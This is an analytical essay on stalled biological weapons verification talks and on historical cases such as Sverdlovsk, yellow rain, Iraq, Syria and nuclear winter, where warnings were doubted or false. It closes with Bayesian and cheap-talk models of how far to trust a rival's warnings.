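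### The negotiations since 2022

In December 2024 the working group nearly called a special conference to set up two bodies, one to advise on new science and another to promote peaceful cooperation. Russia blocked the plan near the end of the session, based on an interpretation of the group's mandate that the vast majority of members did not share. Guthrie described this as using procedural objections to prevent substantive discussion, though he admitted that outsiders could not tell what Russia wanted. Although neither body would have verified compliance, the decision is hard to reconcile with Russia's claim that its efforts to strengthen the treaty have been frustrated.

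Verification did attract more attention in 2025. In August, delegates discussed a new group, open to all members, that would work on compliance and verification for 20 days a year. It would cost about $600,000 a year, roughly 30 per cent of the BWC's existing budget. President Trump then told the UN General Assembly that the United States would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Guthrie asked whether countries would trust such a system if nobody could see how it reached its conclusions. He also warned that any secret information used to train it might leak. In November, China again called for a binding protocol.

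By February 2026 there was a clear consensus that the next review conference should create the verification group, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Delegates still disagreed about what the group should discuss. Some said verification could work only if it was legally binding, while others also wanted to consider voluntary measures. The United States wanted to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require members to destroy any they have. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include Article X's promise of peaceful scientific cooperation.

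The old dispute continued at the August 2026 session. Russia pressed members to consider its earlier proposal on reporting military laboratories abroad, and the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding". By the end of the week, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, including almost all of the text on what the verification group would discuss.

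That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because each agreement is provisional until members accept the whole report. The chair had also set aside some of the hardest questions, including the role of consensus in the new bodies. Bencini was optimistic but warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates privately wondered whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie thought the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice, since its remit would cover investigations of alleged use.

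On 20 October 2026, Russia and 17 other countries, including China and Iran, also asked the UN Secretary-General to review the rules of the mechanism for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The rules date from 1989, so a review may be reasonable. But in 2025 some BWC members had opposed weakening the mechanism before a verification system was in force. The mechanism covers the use of weapons, so it could not have settled a charge that laboratories were developing them. On the day of the request, Russia told a UN committee that it still expected "proper answers" from the United States about Ukraine, according to RIA Novosti.

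The working group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. *AI boosting biological weapons threat*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reported that Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on the report that week so that the 2027 review conference could act on it. Members were due to choose the conference's dates at their annual meeting from 14 to 16 December.

Even if they all agree, inspectors are a long way off. The new group would study verification and report to the following review conference, due in 2032. Guthrie expects negotiations on a verification system to begin only after that, if at all.

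## When have true warnings been dismissed as propaganda?

People may not believe a government's true warning if it has raised a false alarm before. To show that this has happened, a historian must establish that the false alarm came first and that doubters had it in mind when they dismissed the true warning. Doubters usually have other reasons too, such as thin evidence or a wish to stay out of a war, and they might have dismissed the warning for those reasons alone.

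### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city 1,400 km east of Moscow with a military microbiology facility called Compound 19. In March 1980, the US embassy asked the Soviet government what had happened. White House leaks turned the question into a public accusation before the answer arrived (Meselson, 1988, *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*). The United States said that spores had escaped from a biological weapons plant, while the Soviet Union said that people had eaten meat from infected animals. On 24 March, the news agency TASS published a reply called "A Germ of Lying", in which it called the charge part of a plan to spur the arms race and wage psychological warfare (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*).

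The American charge was true, but some eminent American scientists doubted it for more than a decade. The most influential was Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against germ weapons since the 1960s. In early 1980 the CIA hired him as a consultant on the outbreak, so he saw the secret evidence.

His main objection was the timing. New patients had appeared almost daily for about six weeks, but according to textbooks, people who inhale anthrax fall ill within days, and a cloud of spores blows away in hours. The CIA's working group suggested two waves of illness, the first among people who inhaled the spores and the second among people who ate meat from animals the spores had infected. That theory required many cases of intestinal anthrax, but the CIA's informants had reported none. Meselson wondered whether the informants could tell the two forms apart. An American physicist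 who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual.

Meselson doubted the anthrax charge over Sverdlovsk before the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, announced in September 1981 that Soviet allies were using fungal poisons in South East Asia. He had explained his doubts to a congressional hearing on 24 April 1980, in testimony that he quotes in *Corrections and comments on text from Bill Broad* (Meselson, 2001). The poison charge, known as "yellow rain", is the doubtful alarm that people usually connect with Sverdlovsk, but it cannot have caused his first doubts.

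The yellow rain allegation may have hardened the doubts later. Wampler and Blanton think it "likely only bolstered" Meselson's, though they cite no statement by him. Better evidence is an introduction to the 1988 issue of the Federation of American Scientists' journal that published his article. It grouped the two charges, called the evidence for both "largely discredited", and criticized the government for repeating them mechanically every year.

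By then the Soviet Union had a much better cover story. In 1986 Meselson met Soviet physicians who had treated the victims, and in 1988 three Soviet medical officials presented their account to more than 200 scientists and arms-control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They blamed the outbreak on a 29-ton batch of badly sterilised bone meal and showed photographs of damaged intestines. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning biologist, had already written after a 1986 trip to Moscow that the Soviet account was "very likely to be true", according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Soviet anthrax leak revisited as source of covid-19 sought*. Meselson later told the article's reporter, "You can concoct a completely crazy story and make it plausible".

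He has since played down how far he accepted the Soviet account. In Statecraft's interview *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he says he was reporting what the Soviets had told him and had "no great belief" either way. The 1988 article went further, calling the account plausible and saying that more Soviet documents could remove "any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was a natural occurrence". But he also kept asking to visit the city, and his eventual visit proved him wrong.

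#### What settled it

Meselson reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Autopsy slides showed damage typical of inhaled anthrax. His wife, the anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin, led interviews with victims' families, working from a list of 68 dead that officials had compiled from KGB records. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, then mapped where 66 patients had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Fifty-seven had been in a strip about 4 km long running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Five men who lived and worked outside the strip had attended reservist classes at an army base inside it, beginning on Monday 2 April. The wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever did again that month. Farther out on the same line, livestock had died in six villages,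 the most distant 50 km away.

Researchers had also rediscovered studies from the 1950s showing that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms. This removed Meselson's main objection, and the CIA no longer had to assume a second wave of illness from meat. The American charge was correct about the leak, though several details were wrong. Early reports described an explosion, about a thousand deaths and a military takeover of the response. The leak apparently happened because workers failed to replace a filter, and Meselson and colleagues found that soldiers played little or no part in treating the public.

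President Boris Yeltsin, who was the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, said in May 1992 that the KGB had admitted the military was responsible. His statement is weaker evidence than the map, because he gave no details and had political reasons to expose the old regime.

Questions remain about how much anthrax escaped and what the plant was producing. Meselson estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, an amount that could have come from permitted defensive research. American weapons specialists thought it must have been pounds, and the defector Ken Alibek said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. The US government was itself divided in 1980. In the State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, an intelligence committee judged it highly probable that the plant still had an active weapons programme, while the State Department dissented on current production.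 General Valentin Yevstigneev of Russia's defence ministry still denied the leak in 1998, preferring the theory that someone had staged the outbreak to discredit the institute.

### Poison or bee droppings?

The first evidence for yellow rain came from the Hmong, a highland people in Laos who had fought for the CIA and whom the communist government attacked after 1975. Refugees in Thailand described aircraft releasing coloured smoke or an oily yellow liquid that pattered on roofs like rain, followed by vomiting, bleeding and death. By the end of 1981, the US government had counted 260 attacks in Laos, with at least 6,500 dead, and 124 attacks in Cambodia. Haig's physical evidence was a leaf and stem sample from Cambodia on which a laboratory in Minnesota had found trichothecenes, poisons that moulds produce on grain. Tucker (2001) sets out the case on both sides in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*.

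In January 1982 a British defence scientist looked at a sample of yellow rain under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. American officials still maintained that yellow rain was a weapon. They said its makers had added pollen to carry the poison into victims' lungs, and an army analyst called the result a "very clever, clever mixture". But the spots did not turn easily into dust, and their contents were not what one would expect from a factory product. Joan Nowicke, a pollen expert at the Smithsonian Institution, found that the pollen came from plants common in South East Asia and that even two spots on the same leaf held different mixtures. The grains in one sample were hollow, as though something had digested them.

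Thomas Seeley, a zoologist who had studied Asian honeybees, recognised that the description of yellow rain matched bee droppings. In March 1984 he and Meselson watched a swarm in Thailand fly too high to be easily seen and cover an acre or more with yellow spots in a few minutes. Hmong refugees shown such spots identified them as the poison, according to *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008). Chinese villagers had made the same mistake in 1976.

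The chemical evidence also weakened. The US Army's laboratory found no trichothecenes in more than 200 samples, and a British laboratory found none in about 50. Defenders of the charge replied that the poisons break down on leaves within a week and that many samples were not tested for months. That is possible, but the charge then rests on a few early results from laboratories that had not followed the usual safeguards against false positives.

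The interviews were also unreliable. American officials had asked leading questions, and Hmong military leaders had chosen many of the witnesses, who hoped for asylum in the West. When a State and Defense Department team questioned some of them again between 1983 and 1985, it could confirm little or nothing of what they had said.

Bee droppings explain the yellow spots but not every reported death. Tucker leaves open whether Laotian or Vietnamese forces used some other chemical, because many reports matched the times and places of known military operations. Meselson and Robinson think disease, explosives and riot-control gas could account for the casualties. No evidence from Soviet archives has yet resolved the question.

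The United States never withdrew the charge as a whole. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) noted that the Reagan administration was still repeating it that year. In 1991 Robert Gates, then the nominee for CIA director, conceded only that the part about Afghanistan had been false.

In both disputes, outsiders had to decide whether to trust secret evidence. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute said in its 1986 yearbook that it would be wrong to heed American claims of secret proof about toxic warfare. This was sensible advice about yellow rain, but anyone who applied it to Sverdlovsk would have dismissed a true charge. Hoffman (2010) published documents that show Soviet leaders debating the cover-up of their germ-weapons programme. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the United States did not file a formal complaint under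 the BWC. A complaint probably would not have led to an inspection, but it would have made the Soviet refusal harder to overlook.

### Iraq and the British vote of 2013

The best-known false alarm of recent decades is the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons in 2003. A British government dossier of September 2002 said that Iraq could use some of them within 45 minutes of an order. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell described mobile germ laboratories to the UN Security Council, relying largely on an Iraqi defector who later admitted inventing them. After the invasion, American-led inspectors concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production.

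Most of the officials involved seem to have believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 2004, a British inquiry under Lord Butler found no evidence of deliberate distortion. But in 2016, another under Sir John Chilcot concluded that the government had presented its judgements with a certainty that the intelligence did not justify. The difference between deliberate distortion and unjustified certainty meant little to members of the public who remembered the 45-minute claim.

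The claim mattered again after 21 August 2013, when rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed many hundreds of people in Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible. On 29 August Prime Minister David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support a response that might include military action, with a second vote before British forces took part. The House rejected the motion by 285 votes to 272.

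Cameron blamed Iraq for much of the scepticism he faced, telling MPs that "the well of public opinion was well and truly poisoned by the Iraq episode". The government published the committee's conclusions, and Cameron said he was not relying on a secret report that would convince everyone if they could see it. He admitted that it was not absolutely certain who had fired the rockets. Ed Miliband, the Labour leader, argued that evidence should come before the decision and wanted the UN inspectors to report first. His argument was also a criticism of how the decision to invade Iraq was made in 2003.

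The vote on Syria is unusually good evidence, because MPs said at the time that the earlier alarm over Iraq affected their decision. But the vote doesn't show that they disbelieved the new warning. Few MPs disputed that someone had used poison gas, and many who opposed the motion thought Assad was probably guilty. They worried about the legality of an attack, the lack of a plan for what would follow, and the jihadists among Assad's enemies. Iraq contributed to those worries too, since the invasion had gone badly even apart from the missing weapons. If the inspectors had found weapons in 2003 and the occupation had been just as bloody, Cameron might still have lost the vote.

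Iraq may have decided the result, since the margin was only 13 votes. But nobody can separate the MPs who distrusted the intelligence from those who distrusted the plan, because many distrusted both.

### Iraq and the invasion of Ukraine

From late 2021 the United States and Britain warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. The warning was another test of American intelligence after Iraq, though it did not allege a weapons hazard. Russia dismissed it as hysteria. On 15 February 2022, nine days before the invasion, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova announced that Western war propaganda had failed.

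American officials knew that the false claims about Iraq's weapons had damaged their credibility. On 3 February 2022, when the State Department offered no proof that Russia was planning to film a fake attack, an Associated Press reporter brought up Iraq's missing weapons. Asked a similar question on 11 February, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that the government had used intelligence in 2003 to start a war and was now using it to prevent one. On 17 February, Secretary of State Antony Blinken acknowledged to the Security Council that some people doubted the information because earlier intelligence had proved wrong, then made the same argument as Sullivan.

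The officials warning that Russia would invade Ukraine thought that Iraq was making the warning harder to believe. The allied leaders who got it wrong mostly gave other reasons. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told *Le Monde* that French analysts had thought conquering Ukraine would do Russia too much damage and that it had other options. He was right about the damage. President Volodymyr Zelensky complained in January 2022 that talk of imminent war was causing panic, and later said that a public alarm months earlier would have cost Ukraine billions of dollars a month, so his public calm is a poor guide to what he believed. Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, admitted in October 2022 that Brussels had been reluctant to believe the Americans.

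Some of these people may have had Iraq in mind without mentioning it, since it would have been undiplomatic for a French general to say that 2003 had led him to ignore an ally. But before Russia invaded on 24 February, France and the United States disagreed much more about its intentions than about the facts, because publicly available commercial satellite photographs showed the troops. A government with no memory of Iraq could have made the same mistake.

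### Syria's hidden chemical weapons

After Ghouta, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared a stockpile of 1,300 tons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty, could never confirm that the declaration was complete. Poison gas attacks continued, and investigators from the OPCW and the UN found that Bashar al-Assad's government had repeatedly used sarin, chlorine and sulfur mustard. Assad denied it. In September 2013 he compared the American evidence about Ghouta to Powell's speech on Iraq, and in 2017 he called a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun a complete fabrication. Russia suggested that rebels had gassed people themselves to provoke an American intervention.

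The false claims about Iraq's weapons gave Assad a good argument to use with foreign audiences who remembered 2003 and could not visit the sites. They cannot explain why he denied using chemical weapons, since he knew what his own forces had done and Russia was his ally. Foreign audiences also had other reasons for doubt, because many of the witnesses and samples came from rebel-held areas and the governments accusing Assad wanted him out of power.

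After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in. In May 2026 they found chemical munitions that Syria had never declared, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. Syrian teams working with the OPCW had located more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin, mixing equipment, and hexamine, a stabiliser that Assad's forces had used to make sarin. The Algemeiner's *Remnants of Assad’s Chemical Weapons Program Recovered, Syrian Official Says* adds that the authorities had arrested 18 suspects, including several former major generals.

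The discovery shows that Assad's government kept chemical weapons after promising to give them all up. It also strengthens the case against his government over the 2013 Ghouta attack, because its arsenal contained the type of rocket used there, though this doesn't prove who fired the rockets. The new government came from the forces that fought Assad, so it had a motive to incriminate him. But it also handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents and arranged 32 visits by inspectors, which makes a forgery less likely.

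Russia's delegate still told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" and objected to how quickly it seemed to be assigning blame. The search is unfinished, with as many as 100 sites to inspect. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Arms Control Today that he did not expect the country ever to produce a completely accurate declaration, partly because of Israeli air strikes, according to Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

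#### The dispute over Douma

The 2026 discovery does not settle what happened at Douma, near Damascus, in April 2018. More than 40 people died there, and the United States, Britain and France bombed Syria in response. In March 2019 the OPCW reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. In January 2023 a second OPCW team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine cylinders.

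Two inspectors who had worked on the case, Brendan Whelan and Ian Henderson, objected to how the OPCW reached its first conclusion. Their strongest complaint is that the 2019 report did not mention the German military toxicologists whom the OPCW had consulted in June 2018. The toxicologists said that the victims' sudden collapse and heavy foaming at the mouth did not fit chlorine, and they raised the possibility that someone had staged the scene. Maté (2026) quotes the OPCW acknowledging in a legal case that the final report left out information from toxicologists, and reports that an international labour tribunal awarded Whelan damages and told the OPCW to withdraw its decision against him. His article, *‘Highly Protected’*, appeared in the Grayzone, a website that has long championed the two inspectors.

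The OPCW has stood by its findings, and its director-general, Fernando Arias, said in 2020 that the two men's conclusions were wrong. The 2023 report cited another toxicologist, who considered the symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté objects that this expert assessed only selected witness accounts and did not address the foaming.

The OPCW made a serious mistake by leaving out of its Douma report an expert opinion that contradicted the conclusion, even if it had good grounds for rejecting that opinion. It should have published the opinion and explained why it disagreed. The omission does not show that anyone staged the attack, and the tribunal was judging how the OPCW had treated an employee, not how the victims died. The weapons found in 2026 do little to support either side's case. The sarin rockets show what else Assad was hiding, but chlorine is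 a common industrial chemical. A flawed report on Douma does not invalidate the evidence about Ghouta, though people who want to dismiss all the charges against Assad often treat it as if it did.

### Nuclear winter and the freeze

In the early 1980s, opponents of two American campaigns against nuclear weapons suspected that Moscow was behind both campaigns. One called for a nuclear freeze, in which both superpowers would stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. The other was about nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world.

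President Ronald Reagan said in October 1982 that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating sincere supporters of a nuclear freeze. In November he said that foreign agents had helped to create the movement. In December he said that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had been the first to propose a freeze, in February 1981. This was wrong, since Randall Forsberg, an American arms-control researcher, had circulated her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in 1980.

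Reagan could point to real Soviet activity. The Soviet Union had campaigned hard against the American neutron bomb in the late 1970s, and it still had the World Peace Council, its front organisation from the Korean War campaign. In 1981 Denmark expelled a Soviet diplomat after accusing him of paying for peace advertisements. Moscow also tried to encourage the freeze movement, though it had not started it. But Edward Boland, who chaired the House intelligence committee, said its hearings had found no evidence that Moscow directed the movement, and in 1983 the FBI said it did not believe the Soviets controlled it.

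Nuclear winter is a better test than the nuclear freeze, because it is a claim about the atmosphere. Whether a freeze would have been wise is a political judgement, so no later discovery could prove Reagan's opponents right in the way that the map of Sverdlovsk proved the CIA right.

Paul Crutzen and John Birks raised the problem of smoke from fires in a nuclear war in the Swedish journal *Ambio* in 1982. In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published calculations in *Science* suggesting that a large nuclear war could push temperatures in the middle of continents well below freezing, even in summer. Some critics disputed the physics, and others pointed out that the theory was useful to Moscow. Leon Gouré, a specialist in Soviet civil defence, argued in a study for the Pentagon that the Soviet government was exploiting the theory for propaganda and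 that its scientists had borrowed heavily from American models.

A much stronger allegation appeared in 2008, in Pete Earley's book *Comrade J*. Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who had defected in 2000, told Earley that the KGB had invented the nuclear winter story to stop NATO from deploying new missiles in Europe. Tretyakov had not taken part in any such operation but said he had learned of it while training, and no document has surfaced to support him. The KGB may well have spread the theory and later taken credit for inventing it. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that models by Russian and American scientists had pushed him towards disarmament, which would be odd if his own intelligence service had made the danger up.

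Even if Tretyakov was right about the KGB, that would not settle how cold the world would get after a nuclear war. The cooling depends on how much would burn, how high the smoke would rise and how quickly rain would wash it out, and scientists can study all three without knowing what the KGB wanted. By 1986 some American modellers expected a milder "nuclear autumn". From 2007 newer climate models again produced severe and lasting cooling, but in 2018 a team at Los Alamos argued that a regional war would send much less soot into the upper atmosphere than others had assumed. The basic warning has survived, but scientists still disagree about how severe the cooling would likely be.

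People who suspected that the nuclear winter warning was a Soviet operation were mainly reacting to who benefited from it. They did not usually cite an earlier false climate alarm as a reason for doubt. A possible example of such an alarm came later, in 1991, when Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might disrupt farming in South Asia. The smoke stayed too low to do so, and critics of nuclear winter have cited his mistake ever since.

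### How often was the earlier alarm to blame?

The British vote of 2013 is the only case with direct evidence that an earlier false alarm influenced decision-makers, and even there its influence is hard to separate from the memory of a disastrous war. Iraq clearly made some journalists and members of the public more suspicious before the invasion of Ukraine, but the officials who misjudged Russia gave other explanations. Doubts about Sverdlovsk predated the yellow rain allegations, which at most helped sustain them. Assad and his Russian allies would have denied the gas attacks even without the Iraq war. Critics of the nuclear freeze campaign and the nuclear winter theory objected to Moscow's interest in both.

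That makes one fairly strong case, two partial ones and several where the link is missing. These cases are too few and too famous to show how often false alarms lead people to dismiss later true warnings. They probably overstate the effect, because historians are more likely to write about a disbelieved warning when there is a notorious false alarm to blame. They could also understate it, because officials may not admit, or even know, that an ally's old mistake influenced them.

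The two false alarms that seem to have mattered, Iraq and yellow rain, also differ from the campaigns over AIDS and the Ukrainian laboratories in that most of the American and British officials who raised them appear to have believed them. Those officials lost credibility by claiming more certainty than they had. None of these cases shows a government inventing a weapons charge and then failing to persuade people of a real danger because of it.

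## How far should a government discount a rival's warning?

The more often a rival raises a particular kind of alarm when nothing is wrong, the more a government should discount that kind of warning from it. Even complete distrust usually justifies only ignoring the warning, not concluding that there is no danger. If checking is easy enough, the government should check even a warning that is probably false.

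### A worked example

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a neighbour is building a germ weapon, and then a rival says the neighbour is building one. If the weapon exists, there is an 80 per cent chance the rival would give this warning. The government also needs to know the rival's false-alarm rate, which is how often it raises an alarm when there is no danger.

Imagine 1,000 situations like this one. In 50 of them there is a weapon, and the rival warns of it in 40. In the other 950 there is no weapon. A rival with a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent gives 19 false warnings, so 40 of its 59 warnings are true, and the government should raise its estimate of the chance of a weapon to about 68 per cent. A rival with a rate of 40 per cent gives 380 false warnings. Only 40 of its 420 warnings, or about 10 per cent, are true.

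The general method is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds of danger after a warning = odds before it × (chance of a warning if there is danger ÷ false-alarm rate)

A 5 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 19. The reliable rival's warning multiplies those odds by 40, and the unreliable rival's by only 2. If a rival is equally likely to give a warning whether it is true or false, the multiplier is 1 and the warning carries no information.

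| False-alarm rate | Multiplier | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 68% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 4 | 17% | 1.3% |
| 40% | 2 | 10% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 1 | 5% | 5% |

Because real weapons are rare in this example, a source loses most of its credibility after a modest number of false alarms. It loses far more when its false-alarm rate rises from 2 to 20 per cent than when the rate rises from 20 to 40 per cent.

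The starting estimate also matters a great deal. If the government had begun at 1 per cent, the reliable rival's warning would have raised its estimate to only 29 per cent. If it had begun at 20 per cent, the same warning would have raised it to 91 per cent. Two governments that trust a source equally can therefore still disagree about how likely its warning is to be true.

A government may not know which kind of rival it is dealing with. If false-warning rates of 2 and 40 per cent seem equally likely, it should average them to get 21 per cent, which gives a belief of about 17 per cent that the warning is true. Calculating a belief for each rate and averaging those instead would give 39 per cent, which is far too high because most of the warnings it hears will come from the unreliable kind of rival.

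### When is a doubtful warning worth checking?

A warning that is probably false can still be worth checking. Suppose a check would certainly find the weapon if it existed, and finding it would prevent the harm. On average, checking is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds the cost of the check divided by the loss it would avert. If the check costs one-fiftieth of that loss, the threshold is 2 per cent, so the government should check even the unreliable rival's warning, which has a 10 per cent chance of being true.

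In the 1,000 imagined situations, the government would check 420 warnings from the unreliable rival. If each check costs one unit, it would spend 420 units to avert 40 losses of 50 units each, a total of 2,000 units. The policy would therefore be a good one even though more than 90 per cent of the checks would find nothing.

At this ratio the government had reason to check before it heard any warning, because its starting estimate of 5 per cent was already above the threshold. The unreliable rival is useful mainly when it says nothing, because the probability then falls to 1.7 per cent and the government can skip the check.

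The threshold for an inspection rises if the inspection might miss the weapon. If it would find the weapon only half the time, the threshold doubles to 4 per cent. An air strike that would do half as much harm as the weapon has a much higher threshold. Even if the strike were certain to work, the warning would have to be more than 50 per cent likely to be true. A government can therefore reasonably ask for an inspection in response to a warning that is far too doubtful to justify an attack.

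Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, apply similar reasoning to buyers of refurbished phones who cannot fully trust the seller. In their model, how readily a buyer acts on the seller's word depends only on a ratio between the stakes of buying a good phone and those of buying a bad one.

### Cheap talk

The false-alarm rate is fixed in the example, but an accuser chooses when to speak. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and others cannot check it.

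Suppose an accuser gains from being believed whether or not its charge is true. If the charge made listeners more likely to act, the accuser would make it every time. It would then warn just as often when there was no danger as when there was, so listeners should keep their estimate at 5 per cent. In the MIT lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) gives this as a standard case in which messages are always uninformative in equilibrium, meaning when neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

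The theory goes back to Sobel and Crawford's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which mainly concerns speakers whose interests partly match the listener's. *Strategic Information Transmission* shows that such a speaker can credibly report only a range. In an example adapted from Wolitzky's slides, the speaker is an ally that tends to exaggerate. The severity of a danger runs from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely, and the ally wants a response 0.1 stronger than the listener would choose. The ally can then credibly say only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The listener responds at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. An ally that sees a danger of exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying.

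If the listener believed more precise reports, the ally would inflate them. If the ally wanted a response stronger by 0.25 or more, none of its reports would be credible. An ally that exaggerates a little can still give useful warnings, but the listener should not rely much on the details.

An accuser that always wants action may still be credible about where to look. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller offers two goods to a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good it sells, so it can honestly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from a half to two-thirds. Similarly, a government that wants some laboratory inspected might be believable about which of two is more suspicious, even if it can't be trusted on whether either makes weapons. Wolitzky doubts how robust such results are, since even a slight preference between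 the two goods could decide what the seller says.

The conclusion that a rival's messages reveal nothing about the truth also depends on those messages having no cost. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), a model of conflict between suspicious rivals, finds that even a tiny cost of sending messages can make them partly informative, if the cost differs in the right way between kinds of sender. Most public accusations carry some cost, because someone may later show that they are false.

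Experiments suggest that people are more trusting than the theory predicts. *Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) describes one in which a speaker saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it to a listener, who then chose a number. The listener did best by matching the true number, but in one version the speaker wanted the listener to choose a number two higher than the true one. The theory predicts that listeners in that version will ignore the message and choose 3. Speakers did exaggerate, but their messages still tended to rise with the true number, and listeners believed them more than they should have. Messages conveyed less information as the players' interests diverged, as Sobel and Crawford's model predicts. But the players had no history with each other like that of two hostile governments, which may well trust each other too little.

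### The enemy with a clean record

Past honesty may not show a government whom to trust. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models how people decide whether to trust someone whose motives they do not know. In the model, as Crawford summarises it, a friend always tells the truth. A hidden enemy also tells the truth until an important enough opportunity to lie arises, then lies and uses up the reputation it has built.

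Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, give a related numerical example. A board must fill a post for five consecutive terms. A safe candidate is worth half a point to the board each term. A riskier one is worth a full point if he follows the board's preferred policy and nothing if he does not. The board sees a one in three chance that he shares its aims. For a single term it would choose the safe candidate, because the riskier one's expected value is only a third of a point.

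Over five terms, the board does better to hire the riskier candidate at first. Even if he is a hidden opponent, he follows the board's policy for the first three terms to keep the job. In the fourth, he follows it with probability one half, and in the fifth he does as he likes.

Suppose the board sees four good terms. It should raise its estimate that he is sincere only from one in three to one in two, and all of that increase comes from the fourth term. The first three give no evidence either way, because a sincere candidate and a hidden opponent would have behaved identically in them.

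A rival's clean record is good evidence of its honesty only if it includes occasions when a liar would have lied. A rival that has reported cattle diseases accurately for ten years may have had nothing to gain by inventing them, so those reports are little help in deciding whether to believe it when it accuses an enemy of germ warfare during a crisis. But a government would still have been right to use the cattle reports.

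Records can also look better than they should because some lies go undiscovered. In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model, every honest admission of a fault raises the seller's score, but a lie lowers it only if someone detects it. Under their updating rule, if a seller lies about half of the bad phones and gets caught one time in five, the score would settle at about 83 per cent, although the true honesty rate is 50 per cent. If buyers know the detection rate and correct for it, the seller gains nothing by managing the score.

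Their results also suggest when to expect a betrayal. If the score adjusts slowly and conditions stay the same, the seller does no better by building up trust and then exploiting it than by keeping the score constant. But in their simulations, cycles of building and exploiting trust were more profitable than a constant score when demand was seasonal. This fits Sobel's account, in which the enemy waits for an unusually valuable opportunity. For a government, that opportunity might be a war or a vote on sanctions.

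### Mistakes a listener can make

An accuser who would gain from a charge would usually make it whether or not it was true, so the motive is a reason to leave belief at 5 per cent rather than lower it. Some critics of the nuclear winter theory instead treated the motive as proof that the charge was false. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a guide for intelligence analysts, recommends setting aside evidence that doesn't help them judge which explanation is more likely. A charge that the accuser would make in any case is evidence of this kind.

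A government should treat a rival's warning as evidence against the danger only if it has a specific reason to think the rival is more likely to give the warning when the danger is absent. For example, a rival that had really found a germ weapon might prefer to vaccinate its troops quietly, so a loud press campaign could be slightly reassuring. If the rival would go public 30 per cent of the time when the weapon existed and 60 per cent when it did not, the campaign should lower the government's estimate of the chance that the weapon exists from 5 per cent to about 2.6 per cent.

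An opponent can also exploit someone who automatically assumes the reverse of what he hears. In Crawford's example from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, General Kongming lights campfires beside one of two roads and waits there in ambush. The fleeing general Cao Cao assumes the fires are a bluff, takes that road and runs into the ambush.

Listeners may also carry distrust from one subject to another. A government that lies 40 per cent of the time about a rival's weapons might have a false-alarm rate of only 2 per cent for disease outbreaks in its own cities, because announcing them would scare away tourists and trade. Applying the 40 per cent rate to outbreaks would cut belief in a real one from 68 per cent to 10. Some distrust should carry over, since a proven lie shows what officials are willing to do, and more should when the same officials are speaking, the motive is similar and the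 claim is equally hard to check.

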